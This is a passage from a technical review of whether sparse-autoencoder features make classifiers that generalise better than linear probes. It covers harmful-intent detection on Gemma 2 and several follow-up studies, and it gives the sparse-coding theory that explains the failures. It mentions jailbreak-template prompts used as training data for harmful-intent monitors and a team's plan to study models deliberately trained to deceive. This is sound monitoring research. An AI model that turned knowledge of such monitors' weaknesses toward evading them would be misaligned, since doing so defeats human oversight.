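In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of the hypothesis on a practical task, detecting whether a user's prompt had harmful intent. They used activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The 4,046 training prompts combined harmful requests from one public dataset with harmless ones from another. Some harmful requests were inside jailbreak templates, texts meant to get round a model's refusals. Some prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a harmful text. The label depended on what the user wanted, regardless of whether the model would have refused.

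The researchers then tested the classifiers on 1,014 held-out prompts from the same distribution and 3,850 from a shifted one. The shift came partly from held-out jailbreak templates. They scored each classifier by AUC, which here is the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one.

Linear probes had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and held-out prompts and 0.999 on the shifted ones. Single SAE features could not even fit the training data. Probes with about 20 features fit it and did well on held-out prompts from the same distribution, but they did distinctly worse on the shifted prompts. Sparse probes had been expected to do slightly worse in distribution and better out of distribution.

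Unsuitable training data may explain some of the gap between the SAEs and the linear probe. The published SAEs for the chat model were trained on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, without any of the model's own replies. Smith and colleagues fine-tuned them on chat data, which closed only about half the gap. They also trained SAEs on chat data from scratch, and tried resetting some of the features before fine-tuning, but found no systematic difference between these approaches.

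To separate the effect of using few features from the effect of using an SAE at all, the researchers also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions, with no limit on the number of features. They then measured how far the AUC fell below that of probes trained on the original activations.

| SAE | Loss on training prompts | Loss on held-out prompts | Loss on shifted prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
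| Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

With the Gemma Scope SAE, the probe misordered about two more pairs per 1,000 on familiar prompts and 48 more on shifted ones. The reconstruction lacks something the linear probe needs, and an ordinary held-out test would hardly have revealed the loss. The reconstructions may keep cues that work only on the training distribution while losing part of what marks harmful intent in general, or the SAE may reconstruct the shifted prompts less well. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

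Smith and colleagues suspect that the sparse probes failed for a mixture of reasons. Harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not have helped. The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some of them. The dictionary may also represent accidental cues just as well as the real ones. This last possibility undermines the original argument most directly, because a feature can be meaningful and still be irrelevant to the label.

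The task also left sparse probes almost no room to show an advantage, because linear probes already scored 0.999. The result is good evidence that these SAEs lose information that matters on shifted prompts, but it doesn't show how sparse probes would perform on a task where linear probes fail.

### A test on 113 datasets, eight of them shifted

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels to look for such tasks. They expected some to be hard, such as predicting whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page. Most of the experiments used the last token's activation at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. To build a sparse probe, they fitted a logistic regression to the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes.

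A common mistake is to train many SAE probes and report the one that does best on the test data. Some will do well by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues avoided this by using validation data to choose the best method for each dataset, then measuring its performance on the test data. They compared the results of choosing from five standard methods with the results when SAE probes were added to the list. With plentiful training data, they selected an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered average test performance.

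SAE probes gave no meaningful average benefit when the classes were unbalanced, when some training labels were wrong, or at any training size from 2 to 1,024 examples. The theory of sparse rules gives the most reason to expect an advantage when there are few examples, so its assumption that the correct label depends on only a few of the available features probably fails for many of these tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues tested newer SAE designs on Gemma 2 2B and found a slight upward trend that was not statistically significant.

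The researchers tested covariate shift on eight of the tasks. Two had existing test sets with more extreme examples of grammar and logical entailment. For three others, the researchers changed the language of the text, and for the remaining three, they altered the spelling of names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. Validation data from the training distribution can't show which method will work best after a shift, so they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression on the raw activations. Logistic regression generalised better overall.

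They then tested whether accidental correlations explained the poor results. For three tasks on which the SAE probe did badly, they took its top eight features and had one language model describe them. A second model, OpenAI's o1, ranked the features by relevance and put those likely to fail under the shift at the bottom. If irrelevant features were causing the failures, removing the low-ranked ones should have improved performance.

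Keeping only the top-ranked feature raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another. On the third task, recognising politicians, the paper reports an increase of 0.077 but concludes that the task needs all eight features, which would follow only from a decrease. Either way, the gains from removing features were much smaller than the drop caused by the shift, so accidental correlations were not the main problem.

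One feature recognised English sentences containing the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French. They then had GPT-4o translate the phrase into 15 languages. The feature fired most strongly on the English version and not at all on the French one.

Pruning could not have fixed this, because the feature was relevant and its description was accurate for English. In terms of the theorem, the learned rule used only one feature, but that feature's distribution changed. Whether this is a fault in the SAE depends on the model. If Gemma represents the English phrase separately from the general idea of a living room, a feature for the phrase correctly describes the model, and the classifier used the wrong feature. The English training data could not have shown which of the two to choose.

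### Answerable and unanswerable questions

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, studied answerability, or whether a model has enough information to answer a question. This concept takes a different form in each setting. They used SAEs with about 131,000 features on layers 20 and 31 of a chat version of Gemma 2, chose the single features that best predicted answerability on SQuAD, and tested them on four other datasets.

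| Dataset | What makes a question unanswerable | Single features chosen on SQuAD, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | The passage does not contain the answer | About 80% accuracy |
| IDK | The same, in a similar style | A few matched the linear probe |
| BoolQ | A yes-or-no question comes with the wrong passage | Poor |
| Equations | The last equation contains an undefined variable | Several did well |
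| Celebrities | The question asks the age of someone who isn't famous | A few did well |

Linear probes reached about 90% on SQuAD, outperforming single features on familiar data. Their results on the other datasets were also uneven. They did well on the equations dataset but badly on the celebrities dataset, where a few SAE features beat them. At layer 20, both methods generally did worse. When Heindrich and colleagues trained on BoolQ instead of SQuAD, both features and probes mostly did worse on the other datasets.

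Heindrich and colleagues found that layer 20 had good features for BoolQ, the equations and the celebrities, but the search on SQuAD had missed them because they were not the features that worked best there. Combining several features improved accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single feature on the shifted data. They conclude that the standard way of searching for features is inadequate, and suggest that the SAE's training objective and feature splitting may be partly responsible.

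It is possible, though, that the model has no general feature for answerability, in which case a better search on SQuAD wouldn't find one. With 131,000 features to choose from, some will predict almost any label, as Korznikov and colleagues' partly random SAEs showed. The features that do well on different datasets may also detect different things. One that works on the celebrity questions might respond to famous names rather than to answerability, and Heindrich and colleagues suspect that such features exist. To settle this, researchers would need to choose a feature using several of the datasets and test it on one they had left out.

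Smith and colleagues found that a linear probe generalised almost perfectly, but linear probes had weak results in the answerability study, which shows that how well a probe generalises depends heavily on the concept and the data. A developer who has tested a probe only on familiar inputs can't assume that it will work on unfamiliar ones, whichever representation it uses.

### Results in favour of SAE features

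The best-known positive result for language models comes from Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, who built classifiers for biology-related misuse in 2024. They used each feature's highest activation across the prompt instead of its activation at the last token. According to Kantamneni and colleagues, these classifiers slightly outperformed the baselines. Heindrich and colleagues add that, unlike the "living room" feature, the features could generalise well to other languages in some settings, but that even a difference in format between the training data for the model, the SAE and the classifier could harm performance.

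Taking the maximum suits SAE features, because a high maximum means that the feature fired somewhere in the prompt. Bricken and colleagues' baseline took the maximum of each raw coordinate in the same way, but a single coordinate of the residual stream has no particular meaning, so its maximum has none either. Kantamneni and colleagues replaced this baseline with a probe that learns which tokens to attend to:

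$$\sum_t \mathrm{softmax}_t(x_t \cdot q)\; (x_t \cdot v).$$

Here $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$, the learned vector $q$ sets each token's weight, and the learned vector $v$ is used to classify. On 60 of their datasets, SAE probes with pooled features beat last-token baselines 19.6% of the time, compared with 2.2% for SAE probes on the last token alone. The figure fell to 8.7% once the baselines included the new probe, so most of the apparent advantage had come from using the whole prompt. Smith and colleagues found only a small benefit from pooling, perhaps because the model already gathers the relevant information at the token that ends the user's message.

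Jack Gallifant and colleagues also report a success in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025). According to Kantamneni and colleagues, the paper's SAE classifiers beat the baselines on safety-related datasets, but the classifiers read every token while the baselines read only one. The new probe had overturned this kind of comparison. The classifiers also used all of the SAE's features, so their success gives little evidence about whether a few meaningful features transfer better. Gallifant and colleagues reduced each feature to whether it fired or not, but this made no significant difference when Kantamneni and colleagues tried it.

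The clearest gains on shifted data come from image models. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the final layer of three image encoders, using ImageNet photographs. They fitted one linear classifier to the raw activations and another to the SAE codes, then tested both on new kinds of image from the same classes. Each cell in the table gives the percentage accuracy with raw activations, then with SAE codes.

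| Encoder | New photographs | Sketches | Photographs chosen to be hard | Art and cartoons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 75.0 → 75.5 | 62.2 → 63.4 | 58.2 → 61.8 | 75.2 → 66.3 |
| CLIP | 70.2 → 72.5 | 53.5 → 53.8 | 42.1 → 39.6 | 57.5 → 55.8 |
| ResNet | 68.6 → 66.4 | 28.8 → 25.4 | 5.0 → 2.6 | 27.3 → 23.2 |

Accuracy rose in only five of these twelve comparisons, although the abstract reports that SAE features improve out-of-distribution generalisation. Averaged over the four kinds of image, accuracy fell for all three encoders. DINOv2 still gained 3.6 points on hard photographs, whereas SAEs trained without a sparsity penalty performed about the same as the raw activations. To explain this gain, Olson and colleagues suggest that training the SAE on ImageNet makes it easier to fit a classifier for ImageNet classes, and they acknowledge that more tuning might have improved the baselines.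 The loss of almost nine points on art and cartoons fits this explanation, since an SAE trained only on photographs may lack features for other styles.

### Finding faults in datasets

SAE features have worked better as a way to inspect training data. In an early version of the harmful-intent experiment, Smith and colleagues found that one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The harmless dataset contained questions, while the harmful prompts were all instructions. The researchers corrected this and other format differences before running the final tests. They doubt they would have noticed the problem with linear probes unless they had also read the prompts.

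In their main result, the linear probe reached 0.999 on data that the researchers had cleaned with the help of an SAE. Without the cleaning, it would presumably have learned to use question marks too and done worse on the shifted prompts. The example also shows that using a sparse probe doesn't protect against such cues, since a probe limited to one feature could well have used the one for question marks.

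Kantamneni and colleagues found faults in two established datasets. One labels sentences as grammatical or not. A single SAE feature that seemed to detect ungrammatical text often disagreed with the labels, and on inspection the feature was usually right. For example, "An example of these substances be tobacco" was labelled grammatical. Three language models then classified 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote contradicted the label in 25% of cases. On those sentences, the single feature agreed with the majority vote much more often than logistic regression did. A linear probe trained on wrong labels partly learns the errors, which an SAE feature can't do because the SAE is trained without labels.

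In the other dataset, the task was to distinguish ChatGPT's writing from people's. One feature did this with an AUC of 0.82, although it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The AI-written texts were more likely to end in a full stop, while the human ones were more likely to end in a space.

But simpler methods found the same faults. Logistic regression also picked out ungrammatical sentences that had the wrong label. When the researchers ran the ChatGPT classifier over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels write that SAEs still made the work considerably easier, because public tools already exist for browsing features and their descriptions. They also expect a linear probe to miss an accidental cue that is only the second or third most useful, because the probe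 merges all its cues into one direction. They did not test this, and doing so would be a fairer way to look for an advantage of SAEs than comparing accuracy again.

### Whether these are tests of SAEs

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected to how Smith and colleagues framed their results. He thinks even an SAE that split activations perfectly and completely into understandable features might not produce sparse probes that generalise much better than linear ones. The experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, which he regards as a separate hypothesis with fairly weak arguments behind it. He considers the negative results valuable, but as evidence about the limits of interpretability in general.

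The theorem supports him, because its guarantee depends on the correct label being a function of a few features, and a perfect dictionary can't make that true of harmful intent. A comment on Kantamneni and Engels's post gives further reasons why an ideal SAE might lose to an ordinary probe. The tests used the same layer for every task, and the model may not represent the relevant concept as a direction at that layer, or at any layer. In that case, a linear probe can still do fairly well by combining many weakly related features, which a sparse probe can't do. Someone who replied agreed that the choice of layer favours ordinary probes somewhat, but doubted it made a big difference.

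Marks's objection doesn't apply to the probes on reconstructions, which had no limit on the number of features and still lost 0.04 to 0.05 on shifted prompts. This loss is a failure of the SAE itself, and it is the strongest evidence in these studies against relying on SAEs for classification. The failure to recognise "living room" in French is more ambiguous, for the reason given earlier.

A reply in the same discussion argued that if SAEs are built to be useful, failure on a task like detecting harmful intent counts against them whatever the cause. This is a fair way to choose a monitoring tool, but it leaves open whether SAEs describe the model correctly.

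Some participants in that discussion would prefer a test in which people use their understanding of the features to decide which ones a classifier may rely on. Muhamed and colleagues did this when they removed gender features from their classifier for professors and nurses. This approach is attractive because it requires no labelled examples of female professors or male nurses.

Biographies of this kind are too easy a test. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* reports that removing ten features found just after the embedding layer worked better than removing all 45 features chosen from later in the model. Deleting gender-related tokens from the texts also worked, and a classifier can reach similar accuracy using only the token embeddings. A harder test would need a spurious cue that no list of words can capture, such as a writer's level of confidence.

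### Google DeepMind's change of priorities

Smith and colleagues announced in the same post that their team would give less priority to fundamental research on SAEs. They called the probing results disheartening but said these would not have been enough on their own to justify the decision. Other groups had found that SAEs did worse than simpler methods at steering models and removing knowledge from them, and most of the successes were on narrow or artificial tasks. One of the researchers later told Marks that the team disagreed about how much weight to give the probing results.

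The team planned to work instead on comparing versions of a model, on models deliberately trained to deceive, and on models that reason at length before answering. It speculated that the field had invested too much in SAEs. It still recommended them for exploring unexplained behaviour, and encouraged research on why they fail rather than further small improvements in reconstruction and sparsity.

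Google DeepMind has continued to build SAEs for other people to use, and released Gemma Scope 2 nine months after the announcement. Callum McDougall and Arthur Conmy, two of the researchers behind the negative results, led the paper describing it. In the March post, the team had already tested the idea behind Gemma Scope 2's penalty on frequent features.

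## Why SAEs fail on new combinations of known concepts

When a classifier built on SAE features fails on shifted data, the cause may be the dictionary, the encoder or the task. Researchers can't tell which from real activations, because nobody knows the true concepts behind them. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from known concepts and withheld some combinations from training. They could then test the dictionary and the encoder separately on the withheld combinations.

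### Linear representation and linear access

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* separates two claims that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation is the familiar sum of concept directions, written here as $x = Dz$, with the strengths in $z$ and the directions as the columns of $D$. Linear access means that each concept $i$ also has a probe $b_i$ whose dot product with the activation gives the concept's strength, at least approximately. That dot product is

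$$b_i \cdot x = \sum_j z_j\,(b_i \cdot d_j),$$

so the probe has to be nearly perpendicular to the direction of every other concept. The directions themselves may overlap. If concept 1 lies along (1, 0) and concept 2 along (0.6, 0.8), the probe (1, −0.75) reads concept 1 exactly, because its dot products with the two directions are 1 and 0. A third concept pointing elsewhere in the plane would interfere, since a probe in two dimensions can be perpendicular to only one line.

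With $m$ concepts and at most $k$ active at once, a nonlinear method needs roughly $k \ln(m/k)$ dimensions to recover the concepts' strengths, while a linear method needs roughly $(k^2/\ln k)\ln(m/k)$. For a million concepts with 100 active, Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that the nonlinear method needs about 920 dimensions and the linear method about 20,000. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions, which is more than enough for nonlinear recovery but far too few for linear recovery.

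Both figures are rough because the formulas describe growth rates and omit constant factors. In the paper's simulations, nonlinear recovery needed about twice the formula's value, which would raise 920 to about 1,840. The constant in the linear bound is unknown.

The linear bound also requires every probe to work on every possible combination, which is much harder than detecting one concept in typical inputs. Suppose 100 concepts with random directions are active at strength 1 in 4,096 dimensions. A probe for an absent concept overlaps with these directions, so its readings have a standard deviation of about 0.16, and a threshold of 0.5 would give a false positive only 0.07% of the time. But applying that threshold to all million concepts would produce nearly 700 false positives alongside the 100 true ones. A linear probe for harmful intent can therefore work very well in the same space where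 an SAE's encoder makes many mistakes, because the encoder has to detect every concept at once.

Adding a bias and a ReLU does not avoid the linear bound. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* proves this for any non-decreasing activation function applied to each feature separately. The proof doesn't cover TopK, which compares features with one another.

### Compressed sensing

Compressed sensing is the branch of mathematics that explains why nonlinear recovery can succeed. Of the infinitely many codes that produce an activation, there may be only one that uses $k$ concepts or fewer. One condition that guarantees this is the restricted isometry property. It holds if, for some $\delta$ below 1,

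$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert_2^2 \;\le\; \lVert Dz\rVert_2^2 \;\le\; (1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert_2^2$$

for every $z$ with at most $2k$ non-zero entries. In words, the dictionary roughly preserves the length of every sparse code. If two different codes with $k$ active concepts produced the same activation, their difference would have at most $2k$ non-zero entries and $D$ would turn it into zero, which the property rules out. Random directions satisfy the condition with high probability once there are enough dimensions, and the number required grows as $k \ln(m/k)$.

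This guarantee applies only when the dictionary is already known. Learning the right dictionary requires varied data. Peng and colleagues prove that if the data cover each combination of concepts, any alternative dictionary that is efficient in both size and sparsity must use at least twice as many features on some inputs. Training data that lack some combinations don't meet this condition.

### Solving for each input

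Barin-Pacela and colleagues find sparse codes with FISTA, the fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm. For each activation separately, it minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - Dz\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1 .$$

This is nearly the training loss of an L1 SAE, but the dictionary stays fixed and only the code changes. Apart from a momentum term that speeds it up, FISTA starts from a code of zeros and repeats the step

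$$z \leftarrow S_{\eta\lambda}\big(z + \eta D^\top (x - Dz)\big).$$

Here $x - Dz$ is the part of the activation that the current code leaves unexplained, and $\eta$ is the step size. The step strengthens features whose atoms point towards the unexplained part. The function $S$ then moves every strength towards zero by $\eta\lambda$, stopping at zero.

The table traces the version without momentum for the activation (1, 0), with dictionary atoms (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), $\eta$ = 0.5 and $\lambda$ = 0.1.

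| Step | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0 |
| final | 0.90 | 0 |

Both features are active at first because their atoms overlap. As feature 1 accounts for more of the activation, less remains for feature 2 to explain, and feature 2 turns off. Statisticians call this explaining away. Feature 1 ends at 0.9 instead of 1 because the L1 penalty shrinks it. A one-pass encoder with the atoms as its rows would need a bias to keep feature 2 off, but that bias would also make the encoder miss feature 2 where it is weakly present.

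*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) defines an SAE as an amortised, or one-pass, approximation to sparse coding. The amortisation gap is how much worse the SAE's codes are than the best ones. Because training fits the encoder only to the combinations of concepts in its data, the gap can be small on familiar combinations and larger on new ones.

### Three concepts and one missing pair

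The smallest example in the paper has three concepts in two dimensions, with at most two active at a time and strengths between 0 and 1. The training data contain concepts 1 and 2 together and concepts 2 and 3 together, while the test data contain concepts 1 and 3 together. The task is to decide whether concept 1's strength is above 0.5.

Suppose concepts 1, 2 and 3 have directions (2, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The probe (0.5, 0.29) does not respond to concept 2. Its output is the strength of concept 1 minus half the strength of concept 3.

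| Concepts present | In training? | Strength of concept 1 | Probe reading | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at 0.8, 2 at 0.8 | yes | 0.8 | 0.8 | right |
| 2 at 0.8, 3 at 0.8 | yes | 0 | −0.4 | right |
| 1 at 0.8, 3 at 0.8 | no | 0.8 | 0.4 | wrong |

The probe classifies all the training data correctly. Its negative response to concept 3 does no harm there, because concept 1 is always absent when concept 3 is present. The probe can't avoid this response, since ignoring concept 2 fixes its direction. On the new pair, its accuracy falls to 75% if the strengths are uniformly distributed. All its errors are missed detections, which would be serious if concept 1 were a warning sign. The size of the drop depends on the angles between the concepts. If concept 2 were 100 degrees from concept 1 instead of 120, the accuracy would be 84%, and at 150 degrees it would be 62.5%.

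The last activation in the table is (1.2, −0.69). Only concepts 1 and 3 can produce it with at most two non-negative strengths, so a sparse solver that knows the directions and allows no negative strengths gets the right answer. Ruling out negative strengths makes the code unique even though the restricted isometry property fails here, since any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent.

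SAEs also failed on the missing pair. Barin-Pacela and colleagues added a layer of 256 units to one SAE's encoder, and its codes for the familiar pairs became almost perfect. But the SAE still encoded every activation from the missing pair as a combination from its training data. In this small case, at least, the encoder caused the failure.

### Separating the dictionary from the encoder

The main experiments use between 50 and 10,000 concepts with random directions, usually with ten active at once. Concept 1 appears only with concepts from the first half of the list during training, and only with concepts from the second half in the test. The label is again whether concept 1's strength exceeds 0.5, so guessing would be right about half the time. The researchers trained the same kind of logistic classifier on the codes from each method.

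| Method | Source of the dictionary | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| FISTA with the true dictionary | given | about 0.97 at every size |
| FISTA with a learned dictionary | alternates between finding codes and updating the atoms | 0.92 with up to 500 concepts, then falls behind the linear probe |
| Linear probe | none | 0.83 in the same comparison |
| SAEs | learned together with the encoder | no consistent advantage over the linear probe |

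FISTA's success with the true dictionary shows that the activations contain enough information to handle the new combinations. The paper measures recovery by the average correlation between the concepts' true and recovered strengths, which it reports as at least 0.95 in the results section and at least 0.83 in the conclusion. These figures probably refer to different tests, because the 0.95 comes from a graph for familiar combinations and the conclusion describes 0.83 as recovery on new ones. If so, recovery gets worse on new combinations, and the paper's description, "near-perfect", fits the accuracy better than the correlation. The paper is also inconsistent about where learned dictionaries stop beating linear probes, with 500 concepts in the results and 1,000 in the conclusion.

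To find out which part of the SAE was responsible, the researchers kept its dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA. The average correlation stayed between about 0.15 and 0.4 for most designs, while dictionaries learned with FISTA reached 0.75 to 0.95 at the smaller sizes. Starting FISTA from the SAE's own codes made no difference, as expected for a problem with a single best solution. The SAE's atoms had the right lengths but pointed in the wrong directions, which no method of finding codes can correct.

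Replacing the encoder helped a little in some tests. With 5,000 concepts and a better choice of $\lambda$, the correlation for ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs rose from about 0.25 to 0.4, still far below the 0.95 reached with the true dictionary.

TopK is a more important exception to the paper's conclusion that the dictionary is the main fault. With 100 concepts, its dictionary atoms had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true directions, and FISTA using that dictionary reached a correlation of about 0.87 on new combinations. But only about half the features that the TopK encoder selected were correct, and in another experiment with 100 concepts the SAE's own codes had a correlation of only 0.35 to 0.45. If the settings were comparable, the encoder was the larger problem for TopK at this size. The paper's conclusion holds better for ReLU and JumpReLU, and for all the designs when there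 are thousands of concepts.

At 5,000 concepts, the codes were almost entirely wrong. Ten concepts were active, but the ReLU SAE activated about 120 features, of which about one was correct. The TopK SAE activated the right number of features, but only 3% of them were correct. Dictionary learning with FISTA also failed: the directions it learned had an average similarity of about 0.25 to the true ones.

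A shortage of data may explain much of this failure when there are many concepts. The researchers trained on 5,000 activations, each with ten active concepts, so an average concept appears 500 times if there are 100 concepts but only five times if there are 10,000. They also tried between 100 and 100,000 activations, but the results they describe are for 100 concepts. With 1,000 activations, FISTA learned an excellent dictionary, with a correlation of 0.98, while SAEs levelled off or got worse as the data increased. More data therefore doesn't solve the SAEs' problem with 100 concepts, but we can't infer from this what would happen with thousands. In the synthetic tests by Korznikov and colleagues, a TopK SAE recovered almost all of 3,200 equally common directions, so an SAE can in principle learn a dictionary of that size.

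The simulations may also exaggerate the weakness of linear probes. With 100 concepts, the activations had 47 dimensions, barely enough for sparse recovery. If active concepts had equal strength, interference would be about three times as large with ten active concepts in 47 dimensions as with 100 in 4,096 dimensions.

### Results on Pythia and Gemma

On real activations, Barin-Pacela and colleagues could compare the codes only by how useful they were for text classification. They used eight datasets, with labels such as professions, product categories, programming languages and news topics, and each classifier used the full code.

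| Codes | Pythia 70M, layer 4 | Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 |
|---|---|---|
| FISTA with a learned dictionary | 92.38% | 95.79% |
| SAE (TopK for Gemma) | 92.21% | 94.63% |
| Raw activations (linear probe) | 92.21% | 95.62% |

On Gemma, the FISTA codes beat the TopK codes on all eight datasets, by 0.3 to 2.2 percentage points, and beat raw activations on six. Their average lead over raw activations was only 0.17 points in each model. On Pythia, this is about the same as the variation between runs of the linear probe. The Pythia dictionaries were also trained on only 50,000 tokens, far fewer than is usual for published SAEs.

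These results show that FISTA is practical with 16,384 features, but every test used the same kinds of text as the classifiers' training, so the accuracies don't show how any of the methods handles new combinations. According to the paper, no public benchmark withholds known combinations of natural-language concepts. The earlier test on biographies of professors and nurses comes close, but the SAE was almost certainly trained on text about female professors, so the test withholds that combination only from the classifier. A full test would also have to withhold it from the SAE's training data.

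### Better encoders

Encoders still matter despite the evidence against SAE dictionaries, because the two learn together. Vafaii and colleagues point out that wrong codes give the dictionary wrong training signals, and a poor dictionary then limits how good the codes can be. Replacing the encoder after training can't undo the damage it did to the dictionary, so on this view, a better way of finding codes has to be used from the start of training.

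In their iterative method, features that explain part of an activation suppress overlapping ones, as in the FISTA example. On artificial data, the method's advantage over one-pass SAEs grew as superposition increased. On Gemma 2 2B, a dictionary of 524,000 features trained on about 6 million tokens detected concepts as well as Gemma Scope's SAEs, which were trained on 8 billion. But the language-model tests measured concept detection and selective editing, not performance on withheld combinations.

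A larger one-pass encoder takes less compute than optimising the code for each input. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* gave several encoders the true dictionary for 16 concepts in eight dimensions. An encoder with a hidden layer recovered the concepts nearly 10% better than an SAE's encoder, and optimising the code for each input did best. On GPT-2, features from an encoder with a hidden layer had a median description score of 0.83, compared with about 0.6 for an ordinary SAE. Iterative sparse coding also scored only about 0.6, so more accurate inference may not explain the higher score, though the researchers suspect they tuned the iterative method badly. In the three-concept experiment, however, the larger encoder improved results only on familiar combinations.

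Matching pursuit, which adds one atom at a time, can also serve as an encoder. In its simplest form, it never revises a strength after setting it. Suppose two atoms with a cosine similarity of 0.6 are present at strengths 2 and 1. Matching pursuit gives the first atom a strength of 2.6, because part of the second atom's contribution lies in the first atom's direction, and then gives the second atom 0.64. FISTA avoids this error by adjusting both strengths together, though its estimates still have the usual shrinkage.

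Optimising every code is slow. For an SAE designed to need few parameters, *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared a trained encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit, which refits the feature strengths. The two methods chose about 82% of the same features. Refitting the strengths lowered the relative error by 0.024 and made inference 2.6 times slower. For an ordinary dense SAE, the encoder was about 11,000 times faster than matching pursuit.

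In *The Price of Amortized inference in Sparse Autoencoders*, Sun, Wang and Hu (2026) found that greater sparsity usually worsened several faults at once, including absorption, splitting and dead features. They attribute this to the shared encoder. Optimising some or all of each input's code separately reduced the faults. Their locally amortised SAE groups closely related features by their angles, to gain some of this benefit with less computation than solving every input from scratch.

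Closing the gap between the encoder's codes and the best sparse codes improves them only for the dictionary and objective that the researcher has chosen. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that doing so does not show that the best codes contain the intended concepts. They recommend comparing training data, the learning objective and encoding accuracy separately, because any of them can cause a search for a feature to fail.

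### Concepts that lie on manifolds

The experiments give each concept one direction and an independent strength. Bhalla and colleagues' additive model also adds the concepts' contributions together, but it replaces each direction with a manifold. Part of the argument still applies, because a probe for one manifold can pick up interference from another, and a cue that was harmless in training can cause errors when manifolds appear in a new pairing.

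If each of the 100 active concepts lay on a circle and took two active atoms, $k$ would be 200. With a million atoms, the same formulas would then give a requirement of about 1,700 dimensions for nonlinear recovery and 64,000 for linear recovery. Both figures are probably too high because the formulas treat the atoms as independent, whereas a suitable method could search for the two atoms of each circle as a pair.

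The restricted isometry property is a poor fit for tiled manifolds. If 24 atoms are evenly spaced round a circle, a code that gives one atom a strength of 1 and its neighbour a strength of −1 has a squared length of 2, but the vector it decodes to has a squared length of only 0.07. The property can therefore hold only with $\delta$ close to 1. Confusing two neighbouring atoms would count as a failure to recover the code, yet it would barely change the position on the circle. Better measures of success would be the error in that position and whether the method found the right manifold.

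Manifolds also change what counts as a new combination. Features for two different weekdays may never fire together because a date falls on only one day, so a test that combined them would create an impossible input. A better test would use a pairing across manifolds, such as Tuesday with cold weather, and withhold it from training while including Tuesday with warm weather and other days with cold weather. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* leaves open when a nonlinear representation allows linear access.

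A first experiment could use Bhalla and colleagues' artificial circles, spheres and helices. Researchers could withhold certain pairs of shapes from an SAE's training data, then compare its encoder on those pairs with per-input inference, run once with the SAE's dictionary and once with the true shapes. If inference found accurate positions on the new pairs with the true shapes but not with the SAE's dictionary, the diagnosis of a faulty dictionary would extend to manifolds.
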